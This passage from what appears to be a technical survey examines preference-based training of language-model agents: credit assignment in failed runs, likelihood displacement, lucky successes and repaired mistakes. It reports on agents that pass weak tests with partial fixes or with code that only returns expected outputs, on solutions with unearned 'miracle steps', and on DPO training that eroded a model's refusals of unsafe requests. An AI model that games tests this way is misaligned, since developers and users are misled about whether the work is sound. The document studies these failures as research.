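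In ALFWorld, *PGPO* (2026) found that 36% of the steps in failed runs took place in a state that a successful run had also visited. The share rose from 29% early in training to 52% late. This is only a rough measure of how many steps were good, because visiting the same state doesn't prove that the action taken there was sound. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They counted the first search of a failed run as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful run. By training step 140, about 60% of failed runs began with a correct search.

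Both shares grew during training, which makes sense, since a better agent makes fewer early mistakes and its failed runs contain more good steps. A failure label therefore becomes less accurate for individual steps as the agent improves.

### What happens over repeated rounds

This should make later rounds of ETO less useful than the first, and two papers report that later rounds can even lower scores. In Song and colleagues' experiments, scores fell in the third round on WebShop and ScienceWorld and in the second on ALFWorld, where the agent was worse after both the second and third rounds than after imitation alone.

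Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with an 8-billion-parameter research agent, on the easiest level of the text-only GAIA questions. ETO improved at first, but by the third round it scored below its starting model's 46.2%. Their own method trains on selected single steps and kept its gains over the same rounds. This level has only about 39 questions, so each is worth about 2.6 points and the size of the fall means little.

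ETO's results can also vary widely between training runs. *Agentic-DPO* trained it with three random seeds on a retail customer-service benchmark. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the average success rate was 20.9%, close to the 21.7% from imitation, but the standard deviation was 11.8 points. With that much spread, at least one of the three runs must have scored about 14% or lower, which is below the untrained model's 16.5%. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter models didn't have this problem, and ETO improved both by more than ten points over imitation.

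Li and colleagues argue that the agent gradually unlearns correct behaviour because the loss penalizes every step of a failed run. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Their agent explores the same training tasks in every round, and they compare its runs with the same expert runs, so the pairs contain less and less new information. They add that ALFWorld's success-or-failure score, which is coarser than the other two scores, makes repeated training even harder.

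Neither paper tests its explanation, but some evidence bears on the question. In *Agentic-DPO*'s own method, the expert runs are also fixed, but each pair compares two actions at the same point, so no step is punished for a later error. The 2-billion-parameter model still got worse after several rounds, while the 9-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and then mostly levelled off. Overfitting to fixed expert data can apparently cause a decline without any blame spreading across a run, at least in a small model. (The method does treat any action that differs from the expert's as wrong, so it may punish some good alternatives.)

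The other piece of evidence favours unlearning as the explanation for the decline Li and colleagues saw in their repeated-round experiment. Their cost estimate for ETO includes new expert runs in every round. If the experiment also used new expert runs, a fixed expert set can't explain the decline, although the tasks may have repeated.

A developer could separate the two explanations with measurements that neither paper reports:

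| Test | If the cause is unlearning | If the cause is overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the training tasks | Falls along with test success | Holds up or rises while test success falls |
| Probability of sound steps that often occur in failed runs | Falls even on training tasks | Falls mainly on new tasks |
| New tasks and new expert runs each round | Decline continues | Decline shrinks or disappears |
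| Same expert runs, but no penalty on sound steps in failures | Decline shrinks or disappears | Decline continues |

The last two tests are the most informative because each changes only one suspected cause. If both causes are at work, each change would remove part of the decline.

### Likelihood displacement

A third possible cause can arise even when the labels are correct. Chosen items can become less likely even as their lead over the rejected ones grows, as in Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiment. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* when the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen items both fall. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

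Razin and colleagues first showed the effect in a very simple setting, training three small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The probability of the preferred answer dropped by at least 0.21 in every set-up they report. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The effect also appeared in models that had not first been trained to imitate the preferred answers, so the imitation stage that Rafailov and colleagues pointed to can't be the whole explanation.

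The geometry of the model explains how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token $z$ by the inner product of a vector for that token, $W_z$, and a vector $h$ that represents the text so far. On a pair of one-token answers, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. The score of every token in the vocabulary then changes in proportion to

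$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l \rangle$$

In a made-up two-dimensional example, the preferred answer "No" has the vector (3, 1), the rejected answer "Never" has (3, −1), and "Yes" has (−3, 3). The difference between the first two is (0, 2). A training step along that difference raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers "Never" by 2 and raises "Yes" by 6. If their probabilities start at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the probability-weighted average score rises by 2.8. "No" gained less than that, so it becomes less likely even though it was preferred. Subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point toward a different answer.

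For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen and the rejected text. The theory predicts more displacement when the score is higher. When models were trained on groups of 512 ordinary chat pairs with different scores, the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement. In the low-scoring groups, the chosen texts became more likely, as intended. The number of edits between the two texts did not predict displacement.

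The score also tends to be higher when the rejected text is longer. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between internal vectors were positive. If they all had the same value $c$, the score would be $c\,n_w(n_l - n_w)$ for a chosen text of $n_w$ tokens and a rejected one of $n_l$. A failed run that wanders until it reaches the step limit would score high because of its length alone.

Whole-run pairs seem prone to displacement. Both runs attempt the same task with the same tools, and a run that narrowly fails resembles a successful one for most of its length, though seldom word for word. Suppose runs A and D both check the fabric, in slightly different words. Training pushes the check up in the successful run and down in the failed one, and the two effects mostly cancel. What remains depends on the wording, and it could make a third action more likely, such as buying without checking.

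Pairs that differ in only one decision give the most information about where the error is, but they are also the most likely to cause displacement.

The effect can weaken the behavior that the pairs are meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on those same requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Later, *DPO-Shift* (2025) also measured a lower average likelihood for chosen texts on test data after DPO, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) described a general tendency of DPO to drive the probabilities of both chosen and rejected texts toward zero.

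All of these experiments used single replies. Deng and colleagues ran the closest test on agents, but they used GRPO instead of DPO. GRPO also gives every token in a run the same credit, so the problem is similar. Between training steps 60 and 120, the likelihood of correct runs fell steadily while the reward kept rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, and training collapsed. In a separate check, they applied one update for each question and measured how the likelihood of its correct runs changed. During steps 120 to 140, the correct runs became less likely for more than half of the questions.

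Their data also connect the collapse to good steps in failed runs. The likelihood of the agent's first search fell faster than that of its second action, and dropped below it at about training step 110. By then, about half of the failed runs began with a correct search. The timing fits the explanation that training was punishing good searches, but doesn't prove it, because other things also changed during training.

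### Cutting, masking and imitation

Developers can try to protect good steps without giving up whole-run pairs. For example, if the two runs in a pair reach the same point and then diverge, a developer can keep the shared part as context and train only on what follows. This helps when the openings are similar but not identical, but the point of divergence is hard to find. Song and colleagues suggest asking GPT-4 to find the bad action, because most environments don't reveal it.

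Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, used a rule that takes less compute. Their small web agent attempts 125 simple browser tasks in sequence, and GPT-4o demonstrates some of those it fails. The rule keeps the three turns of the demonstration to which the agent assigns the lowest probability. It also keeps the three turns of the failed run to which the agent assigns the highest probability, on the theory that the agent is most prone to repeat them. Trimming only the failed run raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 38 to 40 and cut training compute by 36%, while trimming only the demonstration lowered the number solved to 37.

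A gain of two tasks is close to the variation between repeated runs. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, trimming both runs barely changed success, at 39 of 150 compared with 39.5 without trimming. With SimPO, a related loss that needs no reference model, success on the first benchmark fell from 42 to 40.5. The experiment is better evidence that most turns in a failed run can be dropped safely than that dropping them improves learning. The rule also isn't designed to spare good steps, because an agent's most likely turns are often its routine, correct ones.

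Masking is more selective. A masked step stays in the context but adds nothing to the loss, while a down-weighted step adds less than usual. *SWE-MeM* (2026) applies masks to coding agents that must compress their own memory before they run out of context. When an agent fails to do this in time, the penalty applies only to steps where it had little space left and still didn't compress. This works because the cause of the failure is known and a simple rule can detect it, whereas no such rule can detect that an agent has misdiagnosed a software bug.

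A more general rule would spare any action that a successful run also took in the same state. In ALFWorld, this rule could not apply to about 64% of failed steps, because *PGPO* found that they happened in states no successful run had visited. The rule would also introduce a bias. Suppose a habit that neither helps nor hurts appears in half of the successful runs and half of the failed ones. Over 100 pairs, training pushes it up 50 times and down 50 times, and the effects cancel. If the developer masks the habit in the failed runs because successful runs contain it too, only the 50 upward pushes remain, so training reinforces it.

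The most common repair is an imitation term, which MiroThinker's developers also use. It adds a direct reward for making the chosen run more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)\right]$$

*Agentic-DPO* tested such an imitation term with step-level pairs on a tool-use benchmark. Without the term, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.5% for one model and from 76.5% to 62.5% for another. Both models scored higher than that, at 83.4% and 72.4%, when trained only by imitation with the same data augmentation and no preference pairs.

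Deng and colleagues added a narrower safeguard to GRPO that penalizes an update only when it makes an action in a successful run less likely. With a penalty weight of 0.01, training collapsed at about step 220 instead of step 200, and with a weight of 0.2 it remained stable. Average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for a 7-billion-parameter base model. The 35.0% is the baseline's best published result from before it collapsed, so the collapse doesn't inflate the gain.

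However, *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that DPO's own coefficient shrinks as the margin grows, while the weight on the imitation term stays fixed. A weight large enough to stop displacement ends up dominating the update, which increases the risk of overfitting. In *Agentic-DPO*'s formula, imitation already has a weight of 0.5 at the first update, while the preference term has at most 0.004. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an imitation term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more. For agents, this kind of filter would probably discard many of the failed runs that were nearly right.

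An imitation term also protects a good step in a failed run only if the chosen run contains a similar step. If run A never checks the price, imitating run A won't protect run D's price check. If repeated rounds fail because agents are unlearning correct steps, more imitation should help, but if agents are overfitting to a fixed set of expert runs, imitating those runs more strongly would make the overfitting worse.

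## Lucky successes and unearned wins

Run C bought the first shirt in the search results without reading the listing, and the shirt happened to match the request. In a pair with run D, run C is the chosen run, so training rewards buying without reading and penalizes run D's check of the fabric and price.

A run can pass without deserving it for three different reasons:

- The agent guesses right. It acts without information that it could have obtained, as in run C.
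- The environment happens to cooperate. An agent that forgets to select a colour still buys a blue shirt if the listing opens on blue.
- The check is too weak. A coding agent may fix half of a bug, or write code that returns the expected output for the known tests and nothing else, and still pass.

Guessing mostly adds noise to the labels, because guesses usually fail. An environment that happens to help the agent also adds noise if the help varies from task to task. But if every listing in the training shop opens with the right colour already selected, forgetting to choose the colour never causes a failure, and the labels won't reveal the habit however many runs are collected. A weak check causes the same problem if it always gives a partial fix and a complete one the same label.

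### How many winners are lucky

Bayes' rule gives the share of successful runs that are lucky guesses. As before, let $x$ be the share of runs that follow a sound process, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the success rates with and without one. Then

$$P(\text{lucky} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{(1-x)\,s_0}{x\,s_1 + (1-x)\,s_0}$$

Suppose the agent shops carefully in 70% of its runs and buys blindly in the other 30%, as in run C. Each search returns listings in random order, and exactly one fits. With ten listings, a blind purchase succeeds 10% of the time, close to the 9.6% that Yao and colleagues measured for their fixed rule on WebShop. The table shows the share of successful runs in which the agent bought blindly.

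| Success rate of careful shopping | 4 listings | 10 listings | 100 listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 30.0% | 4.1% |

With ten listings and a careful success rate of 50%, 100 runs produce 35 earned successes and 3 lucky ones. If a harder task cuts the careful success rate to 10%, the runs still produce 3 lucky successes but only 7 earned ones. The lucky share of successes rises because the harder task lowers the success rate of careful shopping but not of guessing. If it lowered both rates in proportion, the share would stay the same.

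These lucky wins don't necessarily teach the agent to guess, because training also discourages what the agent did in the rejected runs. In the middle cell of the table, blind buying appears in about 8% of the successful runs and 44% of the failed ones. Over 100 pairs of the agent's own runs, training therefore encourages blind buying in about 8 pairs and discourages it in about 44.

Training instead makes blind buying more common when guessing works better than careful shopping. With four listings and a 10% success rate for careful shopping, blind buying appears in 52% of the successes and 26% of the failures. This could happen on long tasks, where each extra step of careful work adds another chance to fail. Drawing one mixed pair per task also gives extra weight to the hardest tasks, which have the most lucky winners.

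### AgentLens

*AgentLens* measures how successful coding runs reached their result. The researchers collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. They kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, leaving 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed.

Fixed rules first label each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and planning). The label depends on earlier steps, so reading a file counts as exploration, but reading it again after editing it counts as verification. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps to test the rules. At least two-thirds of the annotators agreed on 96% of the steps, and the rules matched their consensus on 93.8% of those.

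The next stage builds a reference graph for each task by merging five passing runs. Runs that begin with equivalent steps share a path, which branches where they diverge, so the graph can represent several ways to solve the task. A run never appears in the graph that scores it. The quality score is

$$q = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,H + 0.18\,S + 0.12\,W + 0.10\,A + 0.10\,O$$

with every term on a scale from 0 to 100:

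- $C$ is the share of the best-matching path that the run covers.
- $H$, coherence, rises with forward moves, such as going from reading to editing, and falls with backward moves and blind retries.
- $S$ is the share of the reference's kinds of work that appear in the run.
- $W$ compares the order of those kinds of work.
- $A$ compares the individual steps and their order.
- $O$ is 100 if the run passed and 0 if it failed.

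Passing runs with a score of at least 70 count as ideal (229 runs, 20.2%), those from 47 up to 70 as solid (785, 69.1%), and those below 47 as lucky (122, 10.7%). A decision tree then sorted the lucky runs into five categories.

| Category | Runs | Share of lucky runs | Runs with no verification step | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified: a quick fix in at most eight steps | 19 | 15.6% | 100% | 34,000 |
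| Brute force: repeated attempts until one works | 42 | 34.4% | 40% | 857,000 |
| Incomplete: a partial fix that the tests accept | 41 | 33.6% | 44% | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration: long, unfocused searching | 5 | 4.1% | 20% | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid: a sound solution unlike the reference | 15 | 12.3% | 13% | 233,000 |

The minimal runs are most like run C. The incomplete runs passed because the tests were weak. Brute force and repair overlap because a blind retry sometimes corrects an earlier error.

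One task, from the Requests library for Python, accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky runs. In one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug, changed no source file and still passed. GPT-4.1 also passed, after 34 steps of reading and searching without making an edit. If these descriptions are complete, the original code already passed the tests, so a success label on this task doesn't measure the agent's work, but whole-run pairs would still reward every step of both runs.

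The share of passing runs that count as lucky ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A newer model can have a higher share than its predecessor, as Opus 4.6 does at 18.7%. Developers who collect successful runs may therefore get many more lucky ones from one model than from another.

*AgentLens* also scores failed runs. Of the 679 failures, 54.9% scored at least 40, which the paper interprets as a sign of a reasonable strategy with a localized error. This fits the evidence that failed runs contain many good steps, but a failed run's resemblance to a successful one doesn't prove that only one step went wrong.

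### What the 10.7% measures

The share depends on a chosen cutoff. Using a separate set of 278 runs on ten other tasks, the researchers found that a threshold of 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs, and they rounded it up to 47. But they found it with a formula that weights the signals differently from $q$ and leaves out the outcome. Passing adds 10 points to $q$, so a successful run counts as lucky only if the rest of its score is below 37. The data don't show that this cutoff separates lucky successes from skilled ones.

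The "divergent but valid" category shouldn't count as luck. One of its runs reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored low because few of its steps matched the reference graph. Without this category, the share falls to 9.4%. The share also depends on the choice of reference runs. It was 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt the graphs using only runs by other models, and 9.2% when they also removed lucky runs from the graphs.

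A deeper problem is that the score measures how orderly a run is, which doesn't always match how reliable its process is. Showing that a run was lucky would require repeating its process and finding that it usually fails. Opus 4.6, for example, passed more often than GPT-4o (77.3% of attempts versus 34.9%) but also had a higher rate of lucky passes (18.7% versus 4.1%).

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators may agree a step is defective even though replacing it would have no identifiable effect on the outcome. So some of the defective steps that get a successful run labeled "lucky" may be harmless.

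*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, 21.2%, for office, shopping, travel and similar tasks. Runs had to score at least 0.75 on result and 0.60 on process, with Claude Opus 4.8 grading each turn, and the process requirement filtered out the 21.2% as lucky passes. In one of these, the agent got a perfect result after eight turns of irrelevant searches, but scored 0.38 on process. The gap between 10.7% and 21.2% is partly due to different agents and tasks, but a stricter threshold would raise either figure.

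### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Unearned wins are easier to spot in mathematics, because a reader can check whether each step follows from the last. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its final answer was correct. They found six kinds of flaw in solutions with correct answers. In some solutions, the model tested a rule on a few cases and claimed it always held. In others, it relied on an assumption that happened to be true. In a *miracle step*, the correct result appears abruptly after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

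Blind guessing can't explain most of these. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so by the calculation for run C, guessing would produce very few lucky winners. Mang and colleagues therefore made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems on which its solutions had other flaws.

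Mang and colleagues consider memorized answers a likely contributor, but their evidence is correlational. Whatever the cause, having many possible answers protects against lucky guesses only if the model has no shortcut to the right one.

Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, though how often is uncertain. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which every correct answer from the small model had relied on flawed reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be misleading as general estimates because of how the questions were chosen.

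How often correct answers come from flawed reasoning depends on what counts as a flaw. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined solutions to the 2026 AIME by Nemotron 3 Super, which answered 80% correctly. Solutions with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, compared with 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal, for solutions with wrong answers. A correct answer is thus good evidence of sound reasoning but doesn't guarantee it.

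*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a much lower rate of luck. Of 237 solutions, 24 had a correct final answer and an error in the reasoning, but only two of those lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of the two, the model miscounted how a physical system's values were distributed but still got the right total below the threshold. Counting all 24 as lucky would raise the rate from under 1% to 10%.

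These figures come from single solutions, where the model controls every step. They may not apply to agent runs, because an agent also acts on an environment that can hide or expose its mistakes.

### Ranking successful runs against each other

Runs A and C both succeeded, so outcome labels don't distinguish them. A process score can rank A above C, making A the chosen run and C the rejected one. Training on this pair teaches the agent to prefer A's way of succeeding over C's. The data can still include ordinary success-versus-failure pairs.

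Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, tried this on logic and mathematics problems. For a sample of the training questions, they stopped solutions at intermediate points, had the model complete each one several times, and counted the correct answers. They then trained a process reward model to predict those counts for new solutions. A solution's score is a product over its steps:

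$$R(e) = \prod_{j} P(\text{at least } m \text{ of } K \text{ completions succeed} \mid \text{steps up to } j)$$

In the logic experiments, $m$ was 2. Two correct solutions formed a pair if their scores differed by more than a margin. Suppose one solution has three steps, each with a predicted probability of 0.9, for a score of 0.73. Another has steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for a score of 0.16. The difference is 0.57, so with a margin of 0.5 the two form a pair and the first is labeled as chosen.

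The extra pairs helped on most of the tests, though the gains were small.

| Model and training data | Test | Outcome pairs only (%) | With ranked successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LogiQA-v2 | LogiQA-v2 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, LogiQA-v2 | ReClor | 60.4 | 61.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, ReClor | LogiQA-v2 | 47.5 | 47.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, ReClor | ReClor | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-2B, MetaMath | GSM8K | 50.6 | 52.8 |
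| Gemma-2B, MetaMath | MATH | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, MetaMath | GSM8K | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, MetaMath | MATH | 46.3 | 46.8 |

The method is meant to improve reasoning, which accuracy can fail to measure. GPT-4 therefore compared the two LogiQA-v2 models' solutions to 261 questions that both had answered correctly. It preferred the solution from the model trained with ranked successes on about 68% of them. In one example of the fault that the extra pairs are meant to remove, the model trained on outcomes alone rejected each of the four options and then answered A, which was correct.

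Ranking successes can also do harm when the scores are unreliable. When Jiao and colleagues used a score margin of 0.3, they added about 46,000 pairs, and accuracy on LogiQA-v2 fell to 50.4%, compared with 54.4% for plain DPO. A margin of 0.5 added about 28,000 pairs and gave 55.5%, while 0.7 added about 15,000 and gave 54.3%. Close scores probably put many pairs in the wrong order, so the agent learns to avoid solutions that were no worse. Unusual but valid runs, such as those in the AgentLens data, would be especially prone to this error.

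Because the score is based on outcomes, it can also be high for a careless step that happens to succeed. In run C, the agent buys without checking that the listing fits. It does fit, so nearly every completion from that point succeeds and the purchase gets a high score. Scoring the step against a description of good work could reveal the missing check, but someone has to write that description.

### What process scores cost

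Jiao and colleagues limited the computation by sampling completions for only 10% of the LogiQA-v2 questions and using the reward model to score the rest. They still list the resources needed as a limitation, and they didn't test the method on competition-level programming because it requires long outputs. Repeating a 60-turn agent run from many intermediate points would take far more computation than completing a short logic problem.

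Reading a finished run is cheaper. Wu and colleagues' process grader added about 21% to the agents' input token use. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* that judging 258,134 coding runs with GPT-4o would cost about $18,600. Their own score needs no language model and uses seven simple measurements, including whether the agent narrows its search, whether its actions match its stated intentions, and whether it repeats failed commands. Scoring the whole collection takes about 49 minutes and costs less than a dollar in computing time.

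The score agrees reasonably well with human judgment. Software-engineering students compared successful runs on the same task without seeing the scores. They agreed with the score 78.7% of the time when their verdict didn't depend on the order of presentation. However, the score can't be used to tell whether a patch fixes the cause of a bug, so it offers little protection against weak tests.

### Training on the better successes

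Later work on agents mostly drops poor successes instead of using them as rejected runs. *AgentLens* trained no model on its labels, but it describes an experiment to test them, which would compare fine-tuning the same model on well-ranked successes and on an equal number of randomly chosen ones. Li, Liu and colleagues ran this experiment with their own score. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on sets of 1,024 successful runs, all from the same teacher model, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

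| Runs used for fine-tuning | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4 |
| Lowest process scores | 21.8 |
| Random | 24.8 |
| Shortest | 24.2 |
| Highest process scores, matched in length to the random set | 27.0 |
| Highest process scores | 27.6 |
| Highest ratings from GPT-4o | 28.4 |

Fine-tuning the model on the worst-ranked successes made it worse. Length explains little of the difference between the sets, since training on the shortest runs didn't help and most of the gain remained when lengths were matched. But the best-ranked set beat the random one by only 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and each result comes from a single training run. Trials with a 7-billion-parameter model showed no stable difference.

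Wu and colleagues also trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on either the 5,000 best-ranked successes or 5,000 random ones. They report that using the best-ranked runs raised the share of tasks passed at least once in three attempts by 10 to 19 points, but their definition of a pass includes the process score used to select the data. The average task score, which measures only results, is a fairer test, and it also rose, from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest model and from 0.551 to 0.637 for the largest. Because the runs came from several strong models, some of this gain may come from selecting more runs from the better ones.

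Other results are mixed. *SWE-Prime* (2026) trains on only 10% of successful coding runs, chosen for the quality of their process and result and for how well they represent the whole set. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), filtering runs by behaviour alone gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for filtering by outcome alone. But the outcome filter improved results in 8 of 12 settings, and the behaviour filter in 7.

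*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 16 ways of filtering coding-agent runs and concluded that quantity matters more than quality. The advantage of more data grew at 2,000 runs, the largest size tested. This is compatible with the findings of Li, Liu and colleagues, who held the number of runs fixed and could choose from 38,382. A developer with only 2,000 successful runs loses much more by discarding half of them.

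### Whether lucky winners teach guessing

None of these experiments shows that training on lucky winners makes an agent guess more. Among the results for agents, the fine-tuning results come closest. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the model trained on the worst-ranked successes took an average of 63.5 steps per task, compared with 57.6 for the random set and 50.7 for the best-ranked set. The model evidently learned some of the disorder in its training runs. But disorder is different from guessing, and a model that only imitates successes isn't trained on the failed runs in which the same habits did badly. Whole-run pairs include those failures, so they may do less damage.

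The best evidence on guessing itself comes from mathematics. Mang and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model by online reinforcement learning. They rewarded the first for correct final answers. The second received its reward from a model that graded the whole solution against criteria for that problem. In the evaluation, the first copy produced 175 miracle steps and the second produced 50. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the first copy produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution for 26.7% of problems, compared with 62.6% for the second.

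This shows that rewarding the process suppresses unearned answers, but we can't tell whether rewarding outcomes created them, because the comparison has no count of miracle steps from before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, supplied the example scores for the grading model and judged the final solutions. That could have biased the comparison, but a manual check found no bias towards the copy trained on the criteria.

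To test the effect of lucky successes directly, a developer could train two agents on preference pairs with the same tasks and rejected runs, using careful successes as the chosen runs for one agent and lucky successes for the other. The developer would then give both agents new tasks and count how often each acts without checking first. Training a third agent on pairs from its own runs would test the prediction from the shirt example that guessing becomes rarer wherever careful work succeeds more often.

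## Mistakes that were repaired before the end

In run B of the shirt example, the agent put a polyester shirt in the cart, noticed the error, took the shirt out and bought the right one. The agent should learn not to add the polyester shirt, and to remove it if it is already in the cart. A whole-run pair with B as the chosen run teaches the agent both to add the shirt and to remove it.

Suppose B is paired with run D, and both begin with an identical search. From the same page of results, B adds the polyester shirt and D opens the cotton listing. The loss therefore makes the mistake more likely and the sound alternative less likely. In the toy model used earlier, with the same coefficient and step size, if these are the only two actions and the agent adds the polyester shirt with probability 0.20, one update raises that probability to 0.40. If an agent with the wrong shirt in its cart either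 removes it or checks out, with equal probability, the same update raises the probability of removal from 0.50 to 0.62.

### Why more pairs help so little

Over many pairs of the agent's own runs, the average push on a step depends on how the step affects success, so training discourages a mistake only to the extent that the agent fails to repair it. Suppose the agent adds the wrong shirt to the cart in 20% of runs. It always fails if the shirt stays in the cart, and otherwise succeeds 80% of the time. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for the net push against the mistake to be twice its random error.

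| Share of mistakes repaired | Chosen runs with the mistake | Rejected runs with the mistake | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 43% | 14 |
| 80% | 17% | 31% | 68 |
| 95% | 19% | 23% | 880 |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | No number is enough |

As an agent gets better at repairing a mistake, it learns less about avoiding it. If the agent repairs every instance, the mistake doesn't affect whether a run succeeds, so any difference in how often it appears in chosen and rejected runs is due to chance. In a set of 20 pairs, there is about a 40% chance that the mistake appears more often in the chosen runs, in which case training rewards it.

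Filtering can make this worse. Suppose the agent repairs half of its mistakes, and gets stuck until the step limit when it doesn't repair one. If the developer discards truncated runs, as MiroThinker's developers do, the share of rejected runs that contain the mistake drops from 43% to 11%, the same as in the chosen runs. The pairs then provide no evidence against the mistake, even though it halves the agent's chance of success. If the developer also favours chosen runs in which the agent corrects itself, the mistake would become more common in chosen runs than in rejected ones, and training would favour making it.

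Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, derive the same average result for GRPO. If the agent takes an action with probability $q$, and the action adds $r$ to the risk of failure, the expected push on it is

$$-\,q(1-q)\,r$$

before GRPO's rescaling. This is negative for any positive $r$ and zero when $r$ is zero. They conclude that outcome rewards do punish flawed steps on average, which is true but leaves out how weak the punishment is when $r$ is small.

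In ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues' agent repeated actions needlessly more often in failed runs than in successful ones, so training should have reduced the repetition. Instead, the agent made some of these repetitions more consistently. Liu and colleagues attribute this to consecutive prompts in a run being nearly identical, so that an update favouring a good action also favours a similar bad one. They confirmed that an update on one step changes the probabilities of actions at others. This doesn't prove that the spillover caused the repetition, but training pushes only weakly against a mistake that adds little risk of failure, so it would do little to offset any spillover.

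### Step limits, step costs and cluttered context

Repairing a mistake takes extra steps, so a tight step limit can make a repaired run fail. Run A takes five actions and run B takes six. Outcome labels would penalize B's detour under a limit of five, because B would run out of steps before buying, but not under a limit of ten.

A small penalty for each step breaks the tie between runs A and B, so they can form a pair with A chosen and B rejected. In the toy model, training on this pair lowers the probability of adding the polyester shirt from 0.20 to 0.08. But it also lowers the probability of removing the shirt from 0.50 to 0.38, because that step is part of the rejected run.

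Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, address this problem in online reinforcement learning. Their agent analyses satellite data by writing Python code. A successful run earns 10 points, minus 0.1 for each turn and 0.25 for each error. If most runs in a group succeed, a successful run with a long repair can score below the group's average, and training would then discourage the repair. They therefore prevent training from discouraging repair steps in successful runs or reinforcing error steps. Accuracy was 65.9% with this change and 63.1% without it, a difference of five tasks out of 176.

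A repaired mistake also stays in the agent's context, where it can make the agent less likely to succeed. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured this effect by resuming ALFWorld runs from the same point, with the same house state and number of actions left. Before resuming, they inserted failed actions that had changed nothing, along with their error messages. One such failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, while a neutral turn of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

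Even an error that looks harmless therefore makes success less likely on average, and this effect is detectable from outcome labels, but only with a lot of data. The agent succeeds in about 31% of its runs overall. If half of its runs contained such an error, and each error lowered the chance of success by 4.5 percentage points, meeting the criterion in the table above would take about 700 pairs.

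Wang and colleagues get a more direct signal by also rewarding each run for the share of its tool calls that execute without an error. With an 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, this raised success to 41.2%, compared with 31.2% for training on outcomes alone, and error text fell from 8.7% of the context to 2.8%. The score still covers the whole run, which shows that a run-level label can discourage repaired mistakes if it measures something besides the outcome. However, this score would not penalize the mistake in run B, because adding a polyester shirt to a cart is a valid call.

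### Messier successes as training data

Most of the evidence on repaired mistakes comes from imitation training, so it covers only the chosen half of what a whole-run pair does.

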